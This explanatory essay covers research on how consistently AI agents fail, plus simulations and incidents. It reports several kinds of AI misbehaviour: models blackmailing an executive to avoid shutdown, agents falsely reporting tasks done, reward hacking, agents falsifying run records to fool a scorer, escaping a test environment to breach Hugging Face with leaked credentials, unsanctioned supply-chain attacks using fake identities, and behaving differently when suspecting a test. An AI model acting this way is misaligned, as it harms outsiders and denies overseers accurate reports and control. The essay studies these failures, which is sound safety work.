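| SWE-bench Verified | Fix 500 real software problems | Unit tests passed in each of 30 runs |
| Safety questions | Describe how it would respond to, for instance, being shut down | 30 answers to each question |
| Synthetic optimiser | Find the lowest point of a mathematical surface in small steps | Where the model ended up from 4,096 starting points |

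For GPQA and MMLU, the model produced the 30 answers using ten different sets of worked examples, with three attempts per set. Some of the measured inconsistency therefore comes from changes in what the model read before the question. Including this variation is useful for predicting behaviour in the real world, where requests also vary.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose in every task and model they tested as the amount of reasoning or the number of actions increased. They say their most robust finding is that variance dominates on long tasks.

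This finding could have gone the other way, although one reader dismissed it as obvious because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. A mistake that a model makes every time adds to bias, not variance. On a single unit test, more failures mean lower error-incoherence, because the pass rate goes down.

Difficulty might still explain the link between longer reasoning and error-incoherence, since models reason for longer about harder questions. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median amount of reasoning. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with more reasoning. They found a similar pattern in software tasks when they split the runs by number of actions.

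*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts that long reasoning and inconsistent errors go together, but offers an explanation that has nothing to do with the models. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the answers look plausible, while a long argument can make any of them look plausible. Longer reasoning would then lead to more varied answers, no matter who was doing it. This could well be part of the explanation for multiple-choice questions, though it is less obvious how it would apply to software. The critique disputes only that the experiments show the cause, which an operator may not need to know to predict an agent's behaviour.

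The effect of model size is much less clear. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long a fairly large Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. As model size increased, bias fell at a similar rate in every group. Variance also fell, but much more slowly on the questions that needed the most reasoning. Larger models were therefore less incoherent than small ones on easy questions but more incoherent on the hardest. Google's Gemma 3 models showed the same trend on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not. Overall, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

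The researchers used a synthetic optimiser to separate having the right goal from being good at reaching it. They trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves downhill in small steps to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. The models ranged from about 47,000 to about 5 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers concluded that models learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

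The experiment is very different from the work of AI agents, so its result offers little reassurance about them. The training examples all led to the correct goal, so nothing in them would have taught the models a different one. Variance also means something slightly different here than in the other tasks. Each model always took the same path from a given starting point, so the researchers measured differences between starting points rather than between repeated runs from the same one.

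A critic objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the smallest models missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they were inclined to do something else. The critic also thought Anthropic's paper gave too much weight to its few examples of larger models being more incoherent. In most of the experiments, larger models were either more coherent than smaller ones or equally coherent.

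Sohl-Dickstein replied that intelligence and incoherent errors are robustly linked in two of the paper's three settings for examining size and intelligence. But those two are his own 2023 survey and the synthetic optimiser. Only the third measures ordinary language models, and its results are mixed. The evidence that language models' errors become less coherent as the models get larger is therefore weak, though the evidence about longer tasks is fairly good.

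### What more reasoning and repeated answers can fix

Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, which lets it reason for longer, improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This reduction was much smaller than the increase in error-incoherence when a model happened to reason for longer than usual.

These results don't necessarily contradict each other. The researchers guess that a larger budget might give a model more chances to go back and correct itself. Unusually long reasoning within a fixed budget may be a sign that the model is stuck. To look for self-correction, the researchers counted how often Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" while reasoning. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, and higher counts went with higher error-incoherence on MMLU, so a model that often questions its reasoning isn't necessarily correcting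 it.

Combining several answers worked better. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, as expected from theory, while bias stayed the same. If a model's bias² is 1 and its variance is 3, averaging three answers reduces the variance to 1 and error-incoherence from 0.75 to 0.5.

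A company could use this to check an agent's advice before anyone acts on it. The researchers acknowledge that it is harder to use for actions, because an agent often can't undo them. Thirty copies of an agent can vote on whether to delete a database, but they can't each delete it and average the results. Voting also doesn't correct a mistake that all the copies share.

### Do inconsistent failures mean accidents?

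Hägele and colleagues see their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained the AI to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

How consistently an agent fails doesn't reliably show whether its failures are accidents, though. An agent that always mistakes folders called "old" for duplicates, and so deletes a firm's backups in every run, has an error-incoherence of 0. The deletion is still an accident, because the agent neither foresees nor intends the harm. Another agent might knowingly use an administrator's login in three runs out of ten, which is inconsistent but reckless rather than accidental. The prompt can also affect consistency. *From drift to hot mess failures* points out that a looser prompt sometimes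 makes a model fall back on a generic response that is the same in every run but wrong. This lowers variance and raises bias without any change in what the model is trying to do.

An agent can also pursue a stable aim in different ways. For example, an agent that wants to avoid being shut down might hide a copy of itself in one run, argue with its operators in another and disable a switch in a third. Its failures are consistent if researchers score whether it stays running, but inconsistent if they score which method it uses. A commenter on the critique gave the example of games in which the best strategy is to choose moves at random. A perfect player of such a game would appear highly incoherent to anyone measuring its moves, even though it pursues its aim effectively.

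An unwanted aim can be dangerous even if it doesn't appear in every run. By the same arithmetic as for unit tests, an agent that attempts the same act of sabotage in one run in ten, and otherwise does what it should, has an error-incoherence of 0.9. Most of its error is variance because most of its runs are fine. In one of the most inconsistent cases in the researchers' data, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected. If an agent in charge of real systems resisted shutdown that unpredictably, its operators would have good reason to worry about the runs in which it did.

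An agent could settle on a different bad goal in each run and pursue it skilfully until the run ended. Its error-incoherence would be high, but a single run might be enough for a catastrophe. David Johnston, who defended parts of the paper in the discussion of the critique, thought an agent that chose its goals so loosely would probably choose a different one whenever it lost track of what it had been doing, and end up flailing. That seems plausible for long projects without good records, but less so for an agent that keeps notes and reads them.

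Error-incoherence is also the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while consistent and inconsistent errors both become rarer. For example, if a new model reduces bias² from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, error-incoherence rises from 0.40 to 0.67. The measurements could support the claim that a larger proportion of future failures will be erratic, but they can't show that accidents will become more common, or even that takeover will become less likely.

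The critic gave the extreme case of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked why its high error-incoherence should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this would be a much better situation, because any unwanted goal the model pursued would probably differ across copies and change over time. He has a point about coordination, since copies with different goals are less likely to work together against people, and most routes to a lasting takeover would need some such cooperation.

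Retrying helps an agent more when its failures are inconsistent. For example, two agents might each succeed in half of their attempts at a set of tasks. One always succeeds at the same half, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other has an even chance at every task, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. If they can try each task five times, the first still completes only half of them, while the second completes about 97%. An agent that fails erratically is less likely to finish a long plan in one attempt than its best runs might suggest. But if people don't notice its failures, it can try again, so it could be more dangerous than an agent that always fails at the same point.

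### What the experiments leave out

Hägele and colleagues could measure bias only where they knew the right answer, so they used multiple-choice questions, unit tests and mathematical functions. They say this limits what they can conclude about open-ended goals and hidden objectives, both of which a planned takeover would involve. Even the safety questions mostly measured what models said about themselves rather than what they did.

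They also distinguish two sources of bias. A model's behaviour can differ from its training objective, and that objective can differ from what the developers wanted. The researchers think the second difference was negligible in their tasks, but it may not be in the real world. If developers reward an agent for appearing to finish its work, better training will make it better at appearing to finish. The first difference and the variance would both shrink as models improved, so most of the remaining error would come from the objective.

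For this reason they don't conclude that people can stop worrying about AI with the wrong goals. They recommend relatively more research on reward hacking and badly specified objectives, and relatively less on restraining a perfect optimiser that has acquired a goal of its own. This conclusion is narrower than the comparison with industrial accidents suggests. An agent that has learned to cheat is pursuing a goal that its training rewarded, and may do so very consistently.

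Johnston offered a reason to think the results bear on takeover at all, though he wished the authors had argued for it more fully. Many people who fear takeover expect an AI's skills to carry over to new situations better than its good intentions do. Such an AI would competently pursue the wrong goal, so its failures should be consistent. If capable models instead fail erratically, that is some evidence against this expectation. He nevertheless thought the evidence should be described as extremely weak.

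The critic wasn't persuaded even of that, arguing that both bias and variance should fall as models improve, and that a deceptive AI could look erratic but friendly while anyone was measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the measure does cover deceptive AI, because a schemer would consistently produce an outcome that people don't want. That is true only if the schemer also produces that outcome during the test. An AI that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would add little to the measured bias.

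They also disagreed about how far the results extend. Sohl-Dickstein trusts measured trends more than thought experiments, since trends in the overall error of small models have often held for much larger ones. This is reasonable for task length, where there is a trend, at least within the range the researchers tested. But for model size, the direction depends on the experiment, so it isn't clear which trend to extend.

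The critic added that AI companies are working hard to build systems that can solve difficult problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the companies are reducing the total number of errors, not changing the proportion that are inconsistent. Both statements can be true, but success at a long plan depends on the total number of errors. An agent that rarely made errors could carry out such a plan even if nearly all its errors were inconsistent.

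The authors accepted some of the criticism. One of them agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy parts of the blog post about the paper, which the team had written much more hastily than the paper itself, and they revised it. The critique in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* preserves some of the earlier wording, including the heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence". The revised post says only that errors don't necessarily become more coherent with scale. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* for a 2026 machine-learning conference still suggests that future AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

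### Three failures behind one number

Another critic thinks the measure combines at least three kinds of failure, each with its own remedy. An agent may read a warning early in a long task and lose track of it by the time it matters. It may fail to look for a danger that one question would have revealed. Or it may consider everything relevant and still do something harmful because its training left a gap in its values.

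Researchers could distinguish the causes of harmful failures by rerunning tasks that ended badly. If an agent avoids the harm when someone repeats the warning just before the critical step, it had probably lost track of the warning. If it avoids the harm when it has an easy way to ask for more information, it had probably failed to look for that information. Failures that persist after both changes are more likely to come from the agent's values.

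The critic predicts that lost information explains most of the inconsistency, especially in long tasks, and that bad values explain little. This is only a prediction, but it fits the finding that errors become more erratic as tasks get longer. Reminding an agent of its instructions before a risky action is easy and, if the critic is right, would prevent many accidents, though it would not stop an agent that remembers its instructions and ignores them.

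However, the three kinds of failure wouldn't all appear as variance. An agent that never checks whether a folder contains backups might delete them every time, and so might one whose training taught it to value a low storage bill above everything else. Both would have an error-incoherence of 0, although the first needs to learn when to investigate and the second needs different values.

### When one mistake leads to another

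Error-incoherence compares separate runs, so it can't show whether mistakes within a run are connected, which matters a great deal for long plans. Ord's original model, for example, assumed a constant failure rate, so an early mistake in the model could not make later ones more likely.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used an artificial task to study how well models with and without extended reasoning carry out many steps in a row. Small improvements in the reliability of each step make a large difference over a long task. Going from 99% to 99.5% per step would hardly show up in a test of single steps, but if errors are independent, it doubles an agent's half-life (the number of steps it has a 50% chance of completing without error) from 69 to 138.

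A model works from its own earlier output, so its mistakes can also affect what follows. Hägele and colleagues cite a finding by Feng and colleagues that failed lines of reasoning bias a model's later steps and that removing them improves accuracy. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that models are currently very bad at correcting themselves without help.

An agent might get 1% of its steps wrong until its first mistake and 5% wrong after that. If the first mistake comes at step 100 of a 500-step plan, the agent will make about 20 more, compared with four if its error rate had stayed at 1%. The chance of completing all 500 steps without a mistake is 0.7% either way, so a plan that allows no mistakes is no less likely to succeed. But a plan that could survive a few mistakes probably won't survive 20, which gives people some protection against long harmful plans. The extra mistakes also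 create more chances for an accident.

In principle, an agent can escape the influence of its earlier mistakes fairly simply, by starting again with a clean record or removing its failed attempts from what it reads. Developers have good reason to build this into ordinary software agents, because it makes them more useful. It would also make an agent with a bad goal more persistent. Clearing the record can't undo anything the agent has already done outside its own notes. An agent that has corrupted half a database may start again with no memory of having done so, which could make the next accident more likely.

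### What has changed since the models of 2025

Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025, and leading agents can now complete much longer tasks. It isn't clear that anyone has repeated the measurements on models released in 2026. The result about task length could still hold, with the same inconsistency appearing only after many more steps. Newer training methods might also have reduced the inconsistency. Repeating the measurements on tasks that take people days would be much more informative than using another set of multiple-choice questions, although running each task 30 times would be expensive.

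Some newer evidence points the other way. According to *The Consistency Trap*, a blog post from a software vendor, a March 2026 paper called *Consistency Amplifies* found that 71% of failures by Anthropic's Claude were consistent misinterpretations of the task. Such failures would count mostly as bias, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that capable agents fail mainly by being erratic. But the figure is second-hand, and a different set of tasks might give a very different one. An agent that misreads its instructions the same way every time also need not have goals its operators don't share. It could cause the same accident at every company that gives it those instructions.

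The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a more troubling possible counterexample, because many agents worked together for days towards something their developers didn't want. It doesn't directly contradict the measurements, since those agents were trying to get a high score and the authors had warned about reward hacking. But it shows that agents can be consistent enough to do damage together, even if each often makes mistakes.

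## Simulated crises and workplaces

Researchers simulate situations such as a nuclear crisis or an office, and record how models behave in them, to study what a model does with real authority when other people or agents react. Giving a model the same small task many times doesn't show this, though it does show how consistently the model fails.

### Language models in nuclear crises

Some early simulations were war games. Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that the models in that study were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and that their choices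 depended heavily on how the scenario was framed.

Studies like these often ask for a single decision, so they can't show how a crisis develops. Payne, of King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers in games of up to 40 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

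On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action didn't have to match the announcement, and both sides chose at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, with diplomatic pressure, conventional fighting and limited nuclear strikes in between. Payne had ranked them by severity, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

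At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. In the other game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation, counting both sides of the games it played against itself.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or beyond | Threat of a strategic strike or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
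|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (once) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (twice) |

Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves, and after 18% of those at or above the level of tactical use.

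### Strategy, misreading and accident

Most of this escalation was deliberate. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but 60–70% of its more serious actions went further than its announcements. Gemini chose all-out war by the fourth turn of a game about the fear of a first strike. The models were playing national leaders, and they used moves the game allowed to pursue the goals of that role, not to gain power for AI. In a real crisis, the same behaviour would be closer to goal misspecification than to an accident or a takeover.

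Misreading opponents also played a part. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakness and expected a nuclear demonstration at most. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a full strategic strike and won. Gemini, on average, expected its opponents to be more aggressive than they were. That error is probably more dangerous in a real crisis, because a leader who wrongly expects an attack has a reason to strike first.

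But better prediction didn't make the models more restrained. Claude's forecasts in open-ended games were the most accurate of the three models', but it also threatened strategic strikes most often. When it played against itself, both sides found each other's threats believable, and they reached the nuclear level by the fourth turn.

In Payne's games, whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5–15% chance that an accident would replace it with an action one to three steps more severe. The model was told that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the resulting action. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games.

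Two of the three all-out wars came from this rule. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the rule turned both into total war. It had described the campaign as limited to military targets. (Some of Payne's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose total war in these games, but his main text and his account of the results say otherwise.)

Those two wars resulted from deliberate escalation as well as accident. An accident could escalate the conflict by at most three steps, so it could cause total war only after a model had deliberately escalated most of the way there. If each nuclear-level action has a 10% chance of an accident, a side that takes ten of them has a 65% chance of at least one. A model that escalates as a strategy therefore makes accidents both more frequent and more serious.

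Some models also tried to exploit their accidents. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that it looked more reckless than it was and decided to use that reputation to secure its gains. Claude considered using an accident as cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. In real nuclear false alarms, people have had to work out whether a threat was genuine. This would be harder if an opponent exploited its own mistakes.

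Payne's games show how models respond after an error, but not how often agents would make such errors, because Payne chose the accident rate himself. Replaying the games without accidents would better show how much harm the accidents added.

### How much the game resembles a crisis

The most obvious objection is that the prompts encouraged escalation. The two countries resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and the prompts describe one leader as unpredictable and willing to take risks. Payne replies that every model played both sides, and that the models behaved very differently when given identical descriptions. This shows the descriptions didn't determine the outcome, but they may still have made all three models more aggressive.

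The scoring may matter more. On each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead ended the game. The rules therefore rewarded players for refusing to make concessions. In some scenarios, a model was also told that its opportunity might not come again.

There is no human baseline for these games either. National leaders have avoided using nuclear weapons since 1945, but people playing a game without real victims might be less careful. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all of his findings, and notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The models are more likely to help people choose targets or judge how an opponent will react. Aggressive advice from a model is still dangerous if officers have only a few minutes to question it.

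The change in GPT-5.2's behavior between games with and without deadlines is probably the result that applies best to other settings. In open-ended games, it used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. When the scenario had a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its games. Payne can't be sure that the deadlines alone caused the change, because those scenarios also differed in other ways, but a tester who had used only the open-ended games would have thought GPT-5.2 much more restrained than it was. He suspects that its safety training raised the threshold for escalation without ruling it out, although nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

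### Agents with email accounts

Companies already give agents access to email and files, so a simulated office is closer to current use than a simulated war. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up a small group of agents in February 2026 and invited twenty AI researchers to interact with them for two weeks. Some made ordinary requests, while others tried to trick or overload the agents.

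The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools and messaging services. Four used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, long-term memory and access to the chat service Discord. An agent could run commands and change any file in its workspace, including its own instructions. The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches and described eleven cases in detail.

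In the clearest case of incompetence, a researcher who wasn't the owner of an agent called Ash asked it to keep a fictional password secret. Ash revealed that there was a secret, though not what it was, and she asked it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it suggested resetting its whole email setup, which it called a "nuclear" option. She agreed, and confirmed when Ash asked her to. Ash then reset the setup and lost access to its mail, without properly checking whether the password was gone.

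Ash knew that the reset was drastic and did it to keep the secret, so it was not quite an accident. It was not clearly reckless either, since Ash asked for permission twice. But Ash asked the researcher, who had no authority over the email account because it belonged to the owner's system. An agent with better judgement would have asked the owner, or explained that it couldn't delete the message.

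In the case closest to a takeover, a researcher took control of an agent by posing as its owner in a new private conversation. The agent followed instructions to delete the files that held its memory and rules, and to give the researcher administrative access. Too much trust in a displayed name was enough to cause this, without any ambition on the agent's part. An AI agent could deceive another agent in the same way, so one that lacked the skill to seize a company's computers directly might still gain access through the company's own agents.

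The study gives little reason to think that these agents were seeking power. OpenClaw lets agents schedule their own work, but these agents rarely did, and they usually asked people for detailed instructions even when told to act independently. Their mistakes were often mundane. One agent was told to check its email and reply when appropriate, and it kept answering messages it had already answered because nobody had told it when to stop.

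More worrying, several agents reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't. An owner who relied on the report would have no reason to look for the damage. Agents also passed unsafe practices on to one another, which is one way a local mistake can become a cascading failure.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that certain failures were possible, which takes only one example, and did not try to estimate how often agents fail. Their setup also went against OpenClaw's security advice not to give untrusted people direct access to an agent. Some businesses will presumably ignore the same advice, but the study provides no basis for estimating how many, or how often this would lead to harm.

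### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested subgoals related to power more directly, by giving models a reason to resist being replaced. It put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. In the best-known scenario, the agent read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon.

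Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. These models kept track of the emails, identified the affair as leverage and wrote a suitable threat. A model that would fail at a long plan could easily carry out one this short.

The researchers had deliberately left the agent few other ways to avoid replacement, and they put the incriminating information next to the threat in a small set of emails. They also said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. A high rate in this scenario therefore shows that the models would blackmail someone when under strong pressure and given an easy opportunity, but not that they would look for one.

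Claude Opus 4's behaviour also varied with whether it said the situation was real. In a version that asked it to consider this, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. If a model recognises a test, the results can therefore underestimate how badly it would behave in a real situation. The comparison doesn't establish that the model's belief caused the difference, because the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways too.

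### An attack that nobody requested

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether OpenAI's model would attack outsiders to finish a task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the test before the model's public release and published it in September 2026. The design drew on real incidents, including one that July in which agents in AISI's own cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

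Each scenario was a difficult cybersecurity exercise with a specified target. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Most runs began with a summary of the failed attempts, so the researchers could study the later stages of a long task without running all of it. Other language models simulated the network, the internet and the people Astra contacted, so nothing real was at risk. The researchers switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block hacking.

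A model could reach its target indirectly through a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software the target depends on. The summary of earlier attempts didn't suggest this, but in the most serious runs Astra thought of it on its own. It found an open-source project outside the exercise, wrote malicious code and tried to get the project's maintainer to accept it. It sometimes invented identities, made harmless contributions first, or used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

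Astra reached the last stage in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The article counts these as completed attacks, but Souly and colleagues define the last stage as an attempt to deliver the code, and their description includes cases in which the maintainer blocked it. The share of attacks that would have worked is probably lower.

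Astra mostly carried out these attacks in reckless pursuit of its task, which was to solve the exercise. There is no sign that it aimed to keep its access afterwards. It frequently reasoned about which targets were in scope, and sometimes attacked one it had classified as out of scope. It justified doing so by arguing, for example, that the attack was harmless by design, that nobody had explicitly forbidden it, or that no other route was left.

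Like Ash, Astra often asked for permission. In the ten scenarios where it had misbehaved most often in early testing, it asked in 82% of runs. It always got the same automatic reply to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automated. The older OpenAI models never asked. Asking is an improvement, but it protects people only if someone with the authority to refuse is there to answer. A company that lets an agent run overnight with standard automatic replies may be granting permission without knowing it.

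When the researchers added a line to the same ten scenarios saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, Astra took unsanctioned actions against outside targets in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50. Much of the problem was therefore that Astra interpreted ambiguous instructions in its own favour, and such ambiguity is easy to reduce. But an 8% rate after an explicit instruction is still far too high for an agent with real access.

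Astra's lack of skill also held the rate down. In many runs, it couldn't pass a simulated check for human users or get a disposable email address before its time ran out. Souly and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound on what longer runs would produce. Unreliability prevented harm here only because Astra failed early. If it had failed after the maintainer accepted its code, the failure could have harmed other users of the software.

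AISI's follow-up in November, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), found that most of the models it tested sometimes took unsanctioned actions in such simulations, with Anthropic's Mythos 5 doing so most often. When models gave reasons for not going through with an attack, some said that it would be harmful or out of scope, while others pointed to practical obstacles. A model that holds back because of obstacles might attack once it can overcome them. The researchers warn that the reasons were often mixed and hard to interpret, so they don't cleanly separate well-behaved models from incapable ones.

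Astra often discussed whether parts of its environment were real, and it spotted some errors in the simulation. Unlike Claude Opus 4 in the blackmail test, it may have behaved worse because it suspected a simulation, since attacking an imaginary maintainer hurts nobody. Souly and colleagues think this could explain some of the attacks, but they still consider Astra's behaviour concerning. In some runs, Astra said that the maintainer was a real person or that it should treat the effects as real.

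### From a test to the world

OpenAI ranks the two models the other way round. In its simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also says Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope.

Both results could be right, because the tests measure behaviour under different conditions. Suppose Astra seriously misbehaves in 0.05% of ordinary tasks and Sol in 0.1% (both invented figures), while in situations like AISI's the rates are 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. Astra would then misbehave less often overall only if fewer than about one task in 460 resembled AISI's scenarios. This calculation counts every kind of serious misbehaviour equally, although an attack on widely used software could do much more harm than a typical coding incident.

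Neither organisation's test measures how often real tasks put an agent in such a situation. That depends on how companies use agents, how often tasks turn out to be nearly impossible, and how much access an agent has when it runs out of legitimate options. If one real task in a million resembled AISI's scenarios, Astra's 29.2% would mean about 0.3 attempted attacks per million tasks. If one in a thousand did, it would mean about 290 per million.

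The choice of scenarios makes the rates even harder to interpret. AISI's prompt for generating them included guidance about which situations were likely to produce the behaviour AISI was looking for. This is a sensible way to find a rare failure, but it makes the failure look more common than it would be in everyday work. The most useful results in the study are comparisons between models on the same scenarios, or between the same model with and without one extra instruction, which avoid some of this problem.

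A simulation can also miss dangers. AISI based its scenarios on attacks people had already noticed, and according to Help Net Security, AISI considers detecting new kinds of failure an urgent and unsolved problem. A company could train its next model to pass every such test and still learn of a new kind of failure only when it happened outside the laboratory.

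## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face. They succeeded even though they made many mistakes and the project behind the attack was based on a false belief. This makes the attack a good case for studying how far the errors of individual agents limit what a large group of them can do.

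The two main accounts came out on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own technical report on the breach and the events that led to it.

### A test with impossible tasks

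The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent gets a piece of software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", data that proves the agent got in. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other method. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure the most its models could do.

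ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its exercises can't be solved with the specified weakness, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the exercises. OpenAI hadn't meant to set impossible tasks, but it gave some agents enough computing budget to work on them for days. Those 198 exercises make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board they later created.

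About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI later found that training had also rewarded some of the models involved for breaking rules. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, which the site didn't allow, so it took control of the machine and changed the time. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

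The message board also began in training. OpenAI says it intended most agents to work in isolation, but they all used the same internal server to install software. In May, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note on this server asking for it. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own.

OpenAI staff saw parts of this. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, the day after agents gained administrator access to the server, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and the improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the server and it went down. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the message board, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

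### The imaginary check

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents over the next few days. On 8 July, one of them worked out that its exercise was impossible because the program discarded everything the faulty code produced. It had noticed other agents using the same server, so it left a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

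Within hours, the agents found a way to calculate the flag for any exercise, and submitting it would have earned them full marks. They didn't submit it because they falsely believed that an automated scorer would read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They got this belief from the research paper on ExploitGym.

Agents that had seen their flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to find where the flag first appeared in the record. They sometimes warned newcomers not to look at their own flags.

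About ten hours after the first message, another agent arrived with the same impossible exercise. It had a much larger budget, so the board's founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The successor soon had hundreds of agents working on ways to fool the scorer. Some tried to replace the target software with an easier version, some to falsify the records, and others to interfere with the scoring itself. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor issued about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed parts of these assignments on to other agents. Of 30 agents sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with the successor.

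The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period the investigators studied, but they did learn to falsify the record of an action as they took it. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain clear examples, all apparently small tests. The agents did not manage to remove anything already in the record, including the material that had poisoned some transcripts.

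### From the scorer to Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosted records of other AI systems attempting a similar set of hacking exercises. The board's founder thought the records might contain something useful, but access was restricted, so it asked whether anyone had login details. On 10 July an agent found 14 working sets of credentials exposed online and shared them with the board.

Early the next morning, the same agent found a weakness that let it read files on Hugging Face's servers. Another agent reproduced the result and posted instructions, and hundreds of agents abandoned their other projects to join. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on one of the servers and became a leading coordinator of the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents went from access to that one server to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

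About 700 agents took part, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private collections of source code. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded actions. Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no sign that they tampered with its public models and datasets.

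Wijk and colleagues had an AI system read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label their motives. An agent could receive more than one label.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
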